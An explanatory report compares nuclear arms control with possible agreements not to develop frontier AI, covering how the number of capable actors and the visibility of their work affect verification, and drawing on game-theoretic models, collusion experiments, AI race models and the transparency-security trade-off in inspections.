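# Nuclear arms control and agreements to limit advanced AI: how the number of developers and their visibility matter

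## The claim and the background needed to test it

In arms control, states agree to restrain one another's weapons. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre, 2023) defines it broadly to include restraints on research, development, production, deployment and use. Many of the best-known agreements limited weapons that already existed, such as the long-range missiles of the United States and the Soviet Union. Others, called here agreements not to develop, aimed to prevent states from creating a capability at all, and some proposals for restraining advanced AI take this form.

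A common view is that, other things equal, an agreement not to develop a technology becomes harder to reach and keep as more actors become able to build it, and easier as their activity becomes more visible to outsiders. An actor may be a state, a firm or a research group.

On numbers, Lamberth and Scharre write, "The fewer countries necessary, the better." They give the Cold War as an example, because two superpowers could settle most matters between themselves and other countries could follow. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) lists four conditions that favour arms control: there are few developers, they are visible, the line between permitted and prohibited weapons is clear, and the weapon's horror outweighs its military value.

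The reasoning starts from the fact that no authority stands above states. Brundage and colleagues explain that a state usually keeps an arms control agreement because it expects others to build the weapon too if it cheats. That expectation deters cheating only if others would detect it. A government that cannot see what its rivals are doing may assume they are building the weapon and start its own programme as a precaution. Each additional capable actor adds a programme to monitor and could be the first to defect.

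The phrase "other things equal" is important here. Far more countries could make nerve gas than nuclear warheads, yet chemical weapons are the ones nearly all states have renounced. Taken alone, that comparison would count against the claim. Lamberth and Scharre explain the difference by arguing that nuclear weapons have unique military value to the states that hold them, while chemical weapons do not. Any fair test of the claim has to allow for how much the parties want what they are giving up.

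### Three ways of counting actors

"The number of actors" may mean those who can develop the technology, those who supply an essential input, or those who must consent to the agreement. These three numbers differ in the nuclear case.

In *World nuclear forces*, Kristensen and Korda (2026) count nine nuclear-armed states: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. The number of states able to build a bomb is larger and harder to determine. At some point between 1939 and 2012, thirty-one countries had the means to enrich uranium or separate plutonium, the two routes to bomb material.

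The countries that supply nuclear technology are a different set. In 1975, the year after India exploded a nuclear device, seven governments began meeting in London to agree on rules for nuclear exports. They were the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan, according to the group's own history in *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), published by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites. By May 2026 the group had 48 participating governments (Nuclear Suppliers Group, 2026). Fewer than 48 could cut off a determined buyer, because most members lack a complete nuclear fuel industry and import much of what they use.

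Economists would call this a question of market structure, meaning how many firms or states supply a technology or its inputs, how large their shares are, and how hard they compete. A supplier cartel is a group of suppliers that agrees on what its members may sell, to whom and on what conditions. The Nuclear Suppliers Group is a loose cartel. Its members adopt guidelines by consensus, but each government decides its own export licences, and the group has no mechanism for limiting supply.

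The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which would prohibit all nuclear explosions, shows how an agreement can depend on the consent of many states. It enters into force only when 44 named states have ratified it. Reaching Critical Will's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty languishes amidst geopolitical standoffs* explains that these states had research or power reactors at the time of the talks. According to a declaration on the website of Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 178 states have ratified the treaty, but only 35 of the required 44. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, which raised the number missing from eight to nine. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) reports that nine were still missing.

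Nine states have nuclear weapons, and nine states are keeping the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty from entering into force, but the two groups are not the same. Britain and France have nuclear weapons and have ratified the treaty. Egypt and Iran have no nuclear weapons, but either of them alone could keep the treaty out of force by not ratifying it.

The number of capable actors depends largely on the technology and who has mastered it, while negotiators partly choose how many parties must consent before a treaty takes effect. The test-ban negotiators, for example, could have required fewer. Even when a treaty needs few consents, its parties may refuse to stay bound while a capable state remains outside. Studies that count a treaty's signatories may therefore be measuring something other than what the claim is about.

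### What outsiders can see

Visibility is how easily outsiders can learn that an activity is taking place and what it is for. How far the activity has advanced is a separate question, and outsiders may be able to learn some of these things about a programme but not others.

Sometimes the activity itself is hard to find. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, notes that an enrichment plant gives off heat, so analysts can search satellite images for roofs where snow does not settle. In other cases the activity is visible but its purpose is in doubt. Between 2002 and 2006, Syria's atomic energy agency bought large quantities of barite, a dense mineral useful for radiation shielding. Syria told the IAEA that the barite was for hospital radiotherapy rooms, but the shipping papers listed its use as acid filtration. This contradiction contributed to the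 IAEA's conclusion that Syria had very likely been building a secret reactor.

Foreign governments could see how fast Iran's enrichment programme was advancing while still arguing about its aim. Friess, Kütt and colleagues, in *Global stocks and production of fissile materials, 2024*, report IAEA estimates that Iran had 123.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in February 2024 and 274.8 kilograms a year later. Speed matters because of breakout, which means leaving or breaking an agreement and gaining the banned capability before others can respond. A rival that knows a programme exists, but not whether it is a month or five years from its goal, does not know how long it has to act.

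Purpose is hardest to judge for dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a military or prohibited use from a permitted one. It is high for a battleship and low for a centrifuge. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. It affects how much an inspector might learn by accident. An inspector at a uranium plant learns little about the host's tanks or aircraft, but one with access to a technology used in every branch of the armed forces could learn a great deal.

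Verification is the gathering and judging of evidence on whether the parties are keeping an agreement. States can do part of it with national technical means, which are their own satellites, sensors and other remote tools. According to Baker, the earliest American-Soviet limits on nuclear missiles relied on these alone, and on-site inspections came later. The access that lets inspectors prove compliance can also reveal secrets a rival could exploit. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) treats this transparency-security trade-off as a feature of every agreement with monitoring provisions, and the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman have modelled it formally. Better visibility therefore helps an agreement only if the parties can tolerate what it reveals about them.

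### What a limit of zero changes

What a monitor has to detect depends on what an agreement forbids. A ban on use is the easiest to monitor, since the victims of a gas attack generally know about it. A ban on testing can be monitored from a distance. Baker describes a network of about 300 stations that detect nuclear explosions and sample the air for their traces. Limits on numbers require counting, which is feasible for missile silos and bombers. A ban on development is the hardest to monitor, because the monitor must find a laboratory or plant before it has produced anything.

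The categories overlap in practice. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, almost every state promised never to make nuclear weapons, while five recognised nuclear powers kept theirs, so the treaty is an agreement not to develop for most of its members but not all. A test ban is not a ban on development either, because a state can build a weapon without testing the design, as the United States did with the uranium bomb it dropped on Hiroshima.

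An agreement not to develop a technology sets a limit of zero, which makes a small violation matter more. Suppose two rivals may keep a hundred missiles each and one of them hides five more. It now has 105 against 100, and the other side can still retaliate with as many missiles as before. Under a limit of zero, the same five missiles give the cheater a monopoly. If L is the limit and v is the hidden surplus, the ratio of the cheater's forces to its rival's is 1 + v/L. For five hidden missiles, that ratio is 1.05 when L is 100 and 1.5 when L is 10, and it grows without bound as L approaches zero.

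Small violations are also harder to find. If inspectors have a one-in-ten chance of discovering any given hidden missile, independently of the others, their chance of finding at least one of v hidden missiles is 1 − 0.9<sup>v</sup>. Under the higher limit, if it would take fifty extra missiles to upset the balance, inspectors would have a 99.5 per cent chance of detecting a violation that large. Under the limit of zero, where five are enough, their chance is 41 per cent.

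A total ban does make violations easier to recognise, because a single discovered weapon proves one, with no need to count the rest or argue about exemptions. Lamberth and Scharre observe that complete bans have generally held up better in wartime than rules allowing a weapon in some circumstances, which they attribute to the simplicity of the rule. But a missed violation is more serious under a total ban. How serious depends on how quickly the other side could rebuild, as well as on how many weapons are hidden. If it could rebuild within weeks, five hidden missiles would give the violator only a brief advantage.

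### Making a bomb and making a frontier model

A nuclear bomb needs material that can sustain an explosive chain reaction, in practice highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Baker says that acquiring this material is the hardest step and that design and assembly are relatively simple. Inspectors therefore concentrate on the material, which is also unusually easy to track because it is rare and radioactive.

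Natural uranium is about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, usually by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges. According to Friess and colleagues, most power reactors burn fuel enriched to up to 5 per cent, the IAEA treats uranium as directly usable in weapons from 20 per cent, and weapon-grade uranium is usually above 90 per cent.

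Reactor fuel is closer to bomb material than those percentages suggest. Of every thousand atoms of natural uranium, seven are uranium-235. A plant that kept all seven would have to remove about 860 of the other atoms to reach 5 per cent, and only about 132 more to reach 90 per cent. A plant making reactor fuel has therefore already done most of the separation needed for a bomb, and its operators can rearrange the same centrifuges to do the rest. For accounting purposes, the IAEA defines a "significant quantity" as 25 kilograms of uranium-235, roughly the amount it estimates one bomb might take. Iran's 274.8 kilograms, if all of it was at the 60 per cent level Iran had been producing, contained between six and seven significant quantities.

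Reactors produce plutonium when uranium-238 in the fuel absorbs neutrons. A reprocessing plant then separates the plutonium chemically from the spent fuel. Weapon designers prefer plutonium that is more than 90 per cent plutonium-239, but plutonium from ordinary power reactors, which contains 50 to 60 per cent, will still work, even in a simple design. Any country with a civil nuclear industry therefore has some capacity to make bomb material.

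Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A model is a large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that turn an input such as a question into an output. To make one, a developer installs thousands of specialised chips in data centres, which are buildings with the power, cooling and networking to run them together. In a training run, the chips process enormous quantities of text and other data, repeatedly adjusting the parameters to improve the model's predictions. Further training on tasks and graded answers shapes how the model behaves. The finished model is a file. Running it also takes chips, and a developer with more chips can run more copies at once or let each copy work longer on a problem. Compute means both the calculations needed to train and run models and the chips that perform them.

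Chips are the nearest thing AI has to enriched uranium. Brundage and colleagues point out that each chip performs a finite, known number of operations per second and consists of physical materials that an inspector can count and track. Baker adds that production of the most advanced chips is highly concentrated, more so than the sources of uranium and the equipment for processing it. But better algorithms can reduce the compute that a given capability needs, so chips may become less of a constraint over time, whereas a bomb will always need fissile material. Each bomb also needs its own uranium, while a developer can copy a trained model at almost no cost. There is no natural limit to the number of holders of an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run. A single successful secret training run could be enough to violate an agreement not to develop a particular AI capability.

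A data centre's purpose is also harder to see. The same site can train a forbidden model, train a permitted one or answer customers' questions, and it looks much the same from above in each case. Uranium enrichment releases particles that inspectors can collect on a cloth, but Baker finds no obvious equivalent for AI. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) predicts that military AI will be harder to verify than earlier weapons, because software is intangible, develops quickly and has both civilian and military uses.

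### Evidence from a small number of cases

Few historical cases test the claim directly. By Baker's count, nuclear arms control has produced more than a dozen international agreements with verification requirements. Outside the nuclear field, he finds only two major ones since the Second World War: the Chemical Weapons Convention and a treaty on conventional forces in Europe that its members have since abandoned. These agreements are also not independent tests, because the same two superpowers negotiated many of them and, as Lamberth and Scharre note, agreements tend to build on earlier successes.

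The nuclear cases have another weakness as a test. Making bomb material requires large, expensive plants, which limit the number of producers and are visible to satellites. Because producers were both few and visible, it is hard to tell from nuclear history alone which condition made arms control work.

Formal models can separate the effect of the number of players from the effect of monitoring, because a theorist can add a player while holding the quality of monitoring fixed. The results apply only to players who behave as the model assumes. Laboratory experiments randomly assign real people to larger or smaller groups, or to better or worse information, but these subjects play for small sums and don't answer to generals or voters. Datasets of treaties cover real governments and many more cases. However, their measures are crude, and they are biased towards agreements that somebody thought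 worth attempting, because there may be no negotiation to record where a deal looked hopeless.

Researchers can learn from archives and case histories what negotiators feared and why they walked away, which they can't learn by counting treaties. Biological weapons, warships and ozone-depleting chemicals provide combinations of visibility and number of producers that the nuclear cases lack, such as many producers of something easy to see. Researchers can also establish who could build a frontier AI model and what an outsider could detect, but they can't study how an agreement not to develop one has worked, because none exists.

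## Models and laboratory experiments on the number of parties

Economists have long studied how rival firms can keep prices high by agreement when each could earn more by secretly charging less. Courts do not enforce price-fixing agreements, so the firms have to police one another. States that agree not to develop a weapon are in much the same position.

### When restraint pays

The standard model is a repeated game, in which the same players face the same choice in every period. Suppose n parties share a prize worth 1 per period, so each receives 1/n while all keep the agreement. A party that cheats takes the whole prize until the others find out. Cooperation then ends for good, and everyone receives nothing.

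The discount factor, δ, measures how much the parties care about the future. If δ is 0.9, a payment next period is worth 90 per cent of the same payment now. A party that always keeps the agreement receives 1/n now, δ/n next period, δ²/n after that and so on, which adds up to 1/(n(1 − δ)). If the others detect cheating after one period, a cheater receives 1 and then nothing. Restraint pays when 1/(n(1 − δ)) is at least 1, which means

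δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

The threshold rises from 0.5 for two parties to 0.8 for five because each party's share of the prize shrinks as the group grows, while the reward for cheating stays the same.

Now suppose detection takes k periods. The cheater collects 1 + δ + … + δ<sup>k−1</sup>, which equals (1 − δ<sup>k</sup>)/(1 − δ), and the condition becomes

δ<sup>k</sup> ≥ 1 − 1/n.

If k is 4, the thresholds rise to about 0.84 for two parties and 0.95 for five.

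The number of parties that can sustain an agreement therefore depends on how quickly they can detect cheating. With δ at 0.95, two parties can sustain an agreement even if detection takes 13 periods, but five need to detect cheating within four periods, ten within two, and twenty within one. Doubling the size of a large group roughly halves the delay it can tolerate, so a large group with good monitoring may do as well as a small group with poor monitoring.

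Meeting the condition makes an agreement possible but doesn't guarantee one. If every party expects the others to cheat, each does best by cheating too, no matter how patient they all are.

### Where states differ from the model

A firm that undercuts its rivals loses its extra profits once they match its price, but a state that has built a bomb keeps it. If the new capability lets the cheater keep the whole prize permanently, cheating is worth 1/(1 − δ), more than restraint is worth at any discount factor δ. Other states must then detect the project before it is complete, and early enough to respond.

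The time available to respond may also change during an agreement. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that pause frontier AI development while their stocks of chips keep growing. In one example, the follower starts six months behind and would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped. Two years into the pause, with compute doubling every six months, it would need only 5.7 months. A shorter warning time requires more monitoring, and by month 19 the necessary monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to month 32, while doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start. These figures describe an assumed scenario and are not forecasts, but they show how an agreement between only two parties can weaken while both comply.

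The model also assumes that the parties are dividing something they all value, but states may care more about being ahead. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) represents a state's security as its own capability minus ψ times its rival's. If ψ is 1 and both states give up the same amount of capability, neither becomes more secure. Any benefit from restraint must then come from something else, such as lower costs or a smaller risk of disaster.

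### Telling cheating from bad luck

The repeated game also assumes that cheating always comes to light after a known delay. Firms often have to infer it from ambiguous evidence. Stigler (1964), in *A Theory of Oligopoly*, argued that policing a price agreement is mainly a problem of information. (An oligopoly is a market with few sellers.)

A seller may not see the prices its rivals offer in private. It sees its own customers leave, but some would have left anyway. *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) compares inferring secret price cuts from lost customers to judging whether a die is fair. A player who expects to lose 15 rounds out of 50 and loses 20 may be unlucky, but one who loses 400 out of 1,000 at the same odds has good reason to suspect the die.

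Stigler calculated how much business a firm cheating on a price agreement could win before its rivals' losses became suspicious. In a market with 100 buyers, each 95 per cent likely to stay with their usual seller, a cheater with one rival can safely gain about 3 per cent of its average sales. With four rivals, it can gain about 4 per cent from each, or 17 per cent in all. With nine rivals, the total is about 38 per cent. The temptation grows with the number of rivals because the cheater can spread its gains across them, so that none loses enough to be sure of the cheating.

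Better evidence reduces the temptation to cheat. With 400 buyers instead of 100, the five-seller figure falls from 17 per cent to about 8, because random losses tend to even out over more customers. Stigler thought the ideal method of enforcement was to fix each firm's market share, inspect its output and redistribute the gains from any departure from that share. Firms that cannot enforce an agreement well must either set prices only slightly above the competitive level or limit the agreement to areas they can police. Arms negotiators can similarly arrange inspections, accept modest limits or restrict only what they can see.

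However, Stigler's result about numbers depends on evidence from customers moving between sellers, and a secret weapons programme produces no such evidence. Each additional party adds a programme to watch, but also another state that can watch the others. If each rival has an independent 20 per cent chance of discovering a violation, the chance that at least one discovers it rises from 20 per cent with one rival to 59 per cent with four. Larger groups of states could therefore be better at detecting cheating, provided they share what they learn.

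### What happened in the laboratory

In *Two are Few and Four are Many*, Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2001) ran experimental markets of two to five firms, in which subjects chose how much to produce. Firms that collude produce less to raise the price. Pairs colluded to some extent. Groups of three tended to produce about what theory predicts for firms acting independently, and groups of four or five never colluded.

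Subjects in that experiment could not talk to one another, but governments can. Fonseca and Normann (2012), in *Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion*, tested how much talking helps firms collude. They put 168 students into markets of two, four, six or eight firms. In every period each firm named a price from 0 to 100, and the firm with the lowest price sold to all 300 customers, with tied firms splitting the sales. The same group played together for at least 20 periods, after which the game had a five-in-six chance of continuing each time. In one phase of the experiment, players could exchange typed, non-binding messages for a minute before setting their prices.

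| Number of firms | Lowest δ at which collusion can hold | Average price without talking | Average price with talking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 50.4 | 93.5 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 6.0 | 81.3 |
| 6 | 0.83 | 2.5 | 65.0 |
| 8 | 0.88 | 1.1 | 55.2 |

Prices fell as groups grew, with or without talking, but the repeated-game condition predicted poorly where collusion would fail. The chance of continuing, δ in the condition, was 0.83. At that value, four firms could have kept prices high without talking, yet their average price was only 6. Eight firms should have been unable to collude at all, yet they averaged 55 when they talked. Talking raised the average price most in groups of four, by 75 points, compared with 43 for pairs and 54 for groups of eight. Pairs gained least because they already colluded to some extent without talking.

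The effect also continued after communication ended, as groups of four that could talk only in the first phase still averaged 67 in the second. But larger groups had trouble keeping agreements. A common price of 100 lasted an average of 16 periods among four firms and fewer than four periods among eight firms. Once the price in an eight-firm market had dropped below 99, it stayed below 99 in the next period 95 per cent of the time, even though the players could still talk.

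Real cartels show a less clear pattern. Fonseca and Normann cite surveys of prosecuted cartels that found no simple link between the number of firms and collusion, and many conspiracies among larger groups. They suggest that firms with few competitors can often keep prices high without a formal conspiracy, and so have less reason to risk forming one. *Why Factors Facilitating Collusion May Not Predict Cartel Occurrence* (Fonseca, Li and Normann, 2018) makes the same argument from a later experiment. If states behave similarly, some pairs of rivals may restrain themselves without a treaty, and a count of treaties would leave out those cases.

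An experiment in *Collusion as Public Monitoring Becomes Noisy* (Aoyagi and Fréchette, 2009) shows the effect of visibility most clearly. It paired 240 undergraduates in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Two cooperators earned 25 points each, and two defectors earned 16. If only one defected, that player earned 28 and the other 15. In the main treatments, the game had a 90 per cent chance of continuing after each round.

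Players saw a number instead of directly observing their partner's choice. The number averaged 20 if both had cooperated, 18 if one had defected and 16 if both had defected, and the experimenters added different amounts of random noise to it. On a scale where 0 is the payoff from constant defection and 1 the payoff from constant cooperation, pairs averaged 0.85 with no noise, 0.77, 0.70 and 0.47 as the noise increased, and 0.27 with no signal at all.

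Players cooperated under more noise than theory allows. Pairs scored 0.70 at a noise level where the theoretical maximum was 0.49 and the typical random error was nearly three times as large as the effect of one player's defection. Under the heaviest noise, however, the signal was too poor for a continuing relationship to help much. Pairs scored 0.47, which was not significantly better than the 0.42 that players achieved when they met a new partner every round.

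People may cope with noise by being more forgiving. Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette found in *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2019) that subjects used more lenient strategies when their information was imperfect. Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo found in *Flexibility and Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring* that quick reactions no longer helped collusion when monitoring was imperfect. One explanation is that players who can retaliate at once may do so on too little evidence.

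These experiments can't show how many governments are too many. Fonseca and Normann warn against treating their numbers as general cut-offs. The pattern may also differ outside student groups. *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* reports that pairs colluded more often than groups of three when participants could not talk, but the difference was not statistically significant among managers.

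The students in Aoyagi and Fréchette's experiment also had time to learn how useful good information was, while governments facing a new weapon may have only one attempt. Cooperation in the experiment began at almost the same level whatever the noise, and the groups diverged substantially only by the third repeated game. The experiments also don't show how number and visibility interact, since Fonseca and Normann varied the number of players but always gave them perfect information, while Aoyagi and Fréchette varied the information but always used two players.

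### Races for a dangerous technology

So far, more information has made cooperation easier, but some models of technology races reach the opposite conclusion. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds a rival's success. At 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

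Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team reduces its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to a safe rival is worth s × e, so the expected gain is εse/μ. The expected loss is ε/n, the extra risk of disaster if the team would have won anyway. Setting these equal gives s = μ/(en), or full safety if that figure exceeds 1.

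When μ and e both equal 1, the probability of disaster is 0.5 with two teams and 0.8 with five. (These probabilities match the discount thresholds above only because of the values chosen for μ and e.) As the number of teams grows, each is less likely to win and has less to lose by neglecting safety.

Knowing more about capabilities can make the race more dangerous. With μ equal to 2 and e equal to 1, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these probabilities of disaster:

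| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No team's capability | 0 | 0.60 |
| Only its own capability | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Every team's capability | 0.42 | 0.67 |

A team that knows it is weak takes risks to compensate. When every team's capability is public, even a strong team will take risks if it sees a rival close behind.

Extra teams can reduce the danger when each team knows only its own capability, because the weak teams take the risks and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. If μ is 6 and e is 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from about 2 per cent with two teams to 0.5 per cent with five.

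In this model the team with the highest score always wins. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) add luck to a race between two states. They call a race decisive if a small lead in performance greatly improves the chance of winning. Public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when the race is highly decisive. Otherwise it tends to be safer, because states that discover they are far apart compete less, and those that discover they are close have less to gain from cutting corners on safety.

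Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with Cold War examples. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States quickly built up its own. By 1961 it had learned that the Soviet Union had only 4, compared with 40 in the United States. Better information might have slowed that race. The launch of Sputnik in 1957, by contrast, publicly demonstrated Soviet capability and led President Eisenhower to speed up an American satellite programme that he had not treated as urgent. These examples do not test the model, since many other things influenced both decisions.

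Most of this work provides little information about larger numbers of competitors. Emery-Xu and colleagues consider two states. The AI race models in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) and *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) also have two, though both papers acknowledge that a real race could involve more.

The race models can be reconciled with the case for visibility because the two concern different kinds of information. In *Racing to the Precipice*, teams learn how capable their rivals are, but they have no agreement to keep and cannot respond to another team's choice of safety. In the repeated game, the parties learn whether the others have complied. Evidence that competitors are following good safety practices can reduce the pressure on AI developers to cut corners, as Brundage and colleagues argue. Armstrong and colleagues also accept that secrecy, which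 is sometimes safer in their model, could make it harder to build trust and reach an agreement.

Ideally, the parties to an agreement could confirm that nobody was doing forbidden work without learning who would win a race if the agreement collapsed. Inspections often reveal both, which is the problem Coe and Vaynman model. The parties also need some idea of one another's capabilities to judge how much warning they would have of a breakout. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that an AI agreement would be most stable if defecting first improved a party's chance of winning the race as little as possible. By that standard, evidence about capabilities is useful if it helps the parties prevent a large secret lead, but harmful if it mainly shows that a race would be close.

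### When a few large actors are enough

The number of parties may matter less in practice than in the repeated game, where all of them are equally able to take the prize. A few large actors may be able to sustain an agreement while small ones stay outside or join in return for payment. Nearly every country took part in the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals, so a large membership does not by itself make a treaty fail.

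The repeated game can include unequal actors. Let c be the fraction of the prize that a particular party could take by cheating. That party will keep the agreement if its share of the benefits is at least c(1 − δ<sup>k</sup>). If C is the sum of c across all the parties, there is enough to satisfy everyone when

δ<sup>k</sup> ≥ 1 − 1/C.

If each of ten members could take the whole prize, C is 10 and the threshold with one-period detection is 0.9. If two could take all of it and the other eight could take only 5 per cent each, C is 2.4 and the threshold is 0.58, not much higher than for two parties alone. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) gives another reason to discount weak competitors. In its model, a state that is behind and not very capable does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

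Side payments help when a party would otherwise receive too little from an agreement to comply. Suppose two equally capable states receive 80 and 20 per cent of the benefits, and cheating is detected after one period. The state receiving less will comply only if its discount factor is at least 0.8. If the other state transfers enough to equalise their shares, a discount factor of 0.5 is enough for both to comply. The Non-Proliferation Treaty includes a bargain of this kind, in which states without nuclear weapons accept restrictions and gain access to civilian nuclear technology.

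Payments cannot solve every problem that comes from having many parties. They redistribute the benefits but do not reduce C, so if many parties could each take the whole prize, there may not be enough to pay them all. They may also encourage a state to start a programme so that others will pay it to stop.

The large actors can sometimes reduce C by restraining themselves. In Gan's scenario, the follower initially gets 81 per cent of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader, so a pause by the leader slows the follower too. That percentage comes from the model's assumptions, not measurement. A pause would have less effect on a follower with strong research of its own.

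Relying on large actors has another limit, because C measures what cheaters could gain and omits the harm they could do to others. A small laboratory working on a dangerous pathogen might have almost no chance of gaining a military advantage but still be able to start a pandemic. For technologies with that kind of risk, an agreement among the largest powers may be stable but still fail to protect them.

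## A model of monitoring and the secrets it exposes

Even a state that is keeping an arms agreement may refuse to let a rival inspect its factories and bases, because inspections might expose secrets the rival could exploit. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, call this the transparency-security trade-off. They use it to explain why states so seldom settle fears of secret cheating through inspections, even though the world spent about 2.2 per cent of its output on armed forces in 2016.

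### A deal without inspectors

In the model, two states, A and B, divide something they both want, such as territory or influence. B might build a new weapon, and A might monitor B. In each period A either acts against B, by attacking, imposing sanctions or building up its own forces, or offers B a share. B chooses whether to be open or closed to monitoring and whether to accept the offer. B then decides in private whether to work on the weapon. A period's work costs k and succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, B must pay k again for another try. At the start of the next period, A detects the work with probability τ, which is higher if B is open.

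Without a deal, B arms, and A either tolerates this or responds at some loss to itself. B also stays closed because openness would only help A in a conflict, as Coe and Vaynman explain in an appendix. B isn't trying to hide its work, which A expects anyway. Refusing inspectors is therefore weak evidence of cheating. Iraq, for example, obstructed them even after suspending its weapons programmes.

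Under a deal, B refrains from arming and A offers it a larger share. If A catches B cheating, the deal ends. When B is closed and A relies on its own satellites and spies, a deal is possible if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλG.

Here δ is the discount factor. S is the surplus from the deal, which is what the two states save by avoiding arming and conflict. It is also the most A can offer B for complying. G is B's gain from having the weapon compared with being caught and punished. The left side is the surplus B could lose by cheating, multiplied by the chance that A finds out. A finds out if the work succeeds, because success becomes public, or if the work fails and A detects it. The right side is what B expects to gain from one period of cheating.

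Suppose the thing in dispute is worth 1 per period, or 100 in total when δ is 0.99. Conflict would leave A with 54 and B with 40 and destroy the other 6, so S is 6. Once armed, B would have 60, so G is 20. A can offer B up to 46 for complying. When k is 0.5 and λ is 0.1, the deal holds if A has at least a 17 per cent chance of detecting each period's work.

| Illustrative case | Detection needed per period | Chance that a persistent cheater arms before A detects it |
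|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 17% | 40% |
| λ doubled to 0.2 | 48% | 34% |
| G doubled to 40 | 54% | 17% |
| S doubled to 12 | 3% | 80% |

For simplicity, S stays at 6 in the rows that change λ or G. In the full model, a faster or more valuable weapon can also change what each side would get without a deal, and so change S.

The last column shows that, at the starting values, B would have a 40 per cent chance of getting the weapon if it kept trying. Success would leave B 14 better off than compliance, while detection would leave it 6 worse off. B would also spend 0.5 a period for about four periods. The deal still holds because, on average, these gains and losses roughly cancel. Monitoring at this level deters a government that weighs gains and losses as the model assumes, but it offers little protection against one that wants the weapon whatever the consequences.

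Coe and Vaynman draw several predictions from the condition. A state with more nuclear expertise needs closer monitoring, because its λ is higher. Cheating is more dangerous under a limit of zero, which makes G larger and also calls for closer monitoring. States can limit large warships without inspectors, as the naval powers did between the world wars, because a spy can see a battleship under construction.

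### What inspectors may learn

If A's own intelligence is too weak, B can open itself to monitoring and raise τ. But B must then worry about what A will do with the information, and A must worry that B will expel the inspectors and start arming. Let W be A's payoff from a conflict that begins while B is open, N be B's payoff once armed and C be B's payoff without a deal. Besides the condition above, an open deal requires that

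1 + δW − k + δ[λN + (1 − λ)C] ≤ 1/(1 − δ).

The right side is the value of everything the two states have to divide. The left side is what A could get by exploiting B's openness plus what B could get by closing itself and arming. If the left side is larger, no division gives both states enough reason to keep the deal. In the example, N is 60 and C is 40, so W can rise from 54 to about 58.5 before the deal becomes impossible.

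Suppose A can detect 10 per cent of violations unaided, which is too few to support a deal, and each further percentage point of detection exposes secrets that would shift 0.1 from B to A in a conflict. Any detection rate between about 18 and 55 per cent then supports a deal. If each point shifts 0.5 instead, A gains too much from inspections once detection passes 19 per cent. But deterring B would take a rate of 99 per cent, because B's exposed secrets leave it worse off if the deal collapses and give it more reason to want the weapon. No detection rate can therefore deter B without exposing too many of its secrets.

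How quickly access becomes dangerous depends on the weapon and on the country. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing fissile material with a ban on turning it into weapons. Reactors and enrichment plants are large, few and slow, whereas a state could assemble weapons on a small scale at many military bases and pass the work off as conventional explosives testing. To check for this, inspectors would have to visit those bases, where they would see much else. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran included extensive monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of the bases where Iran had reportedly tested high explosives. Critics called this a loophole. Coe and Vaynman reply that Iran might have refused any deal that closed it, since access to the bases could have helped the United States choose targets.

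The country matters because some governments have more to lose from inspections. A state that keeps its economy, army and internal quarrels secret takes a larger risk with every visit than one with a free press and civilian-owned plants, where much of what an inspector might notice is already public.

An independent inspectorate could in principle remove the problem by reporting only whether B was complying, but both states would have to trust it. A might suspect it of suppressing evidence, and B might fear that A's spies had infiltrated it, as American intelligence reportedly infiltrated the United Nations inspectors in Iraq. Better technology doesn't always help either. A better satellite might spare B an inspection, but a better sensor inside B's factory might expose more of its secrets. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* proposes judging a new tool by whether it improves monitoring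 from outside, whether a state can demonstrably control the information it gives away, and whether the tool makes concealment easier.

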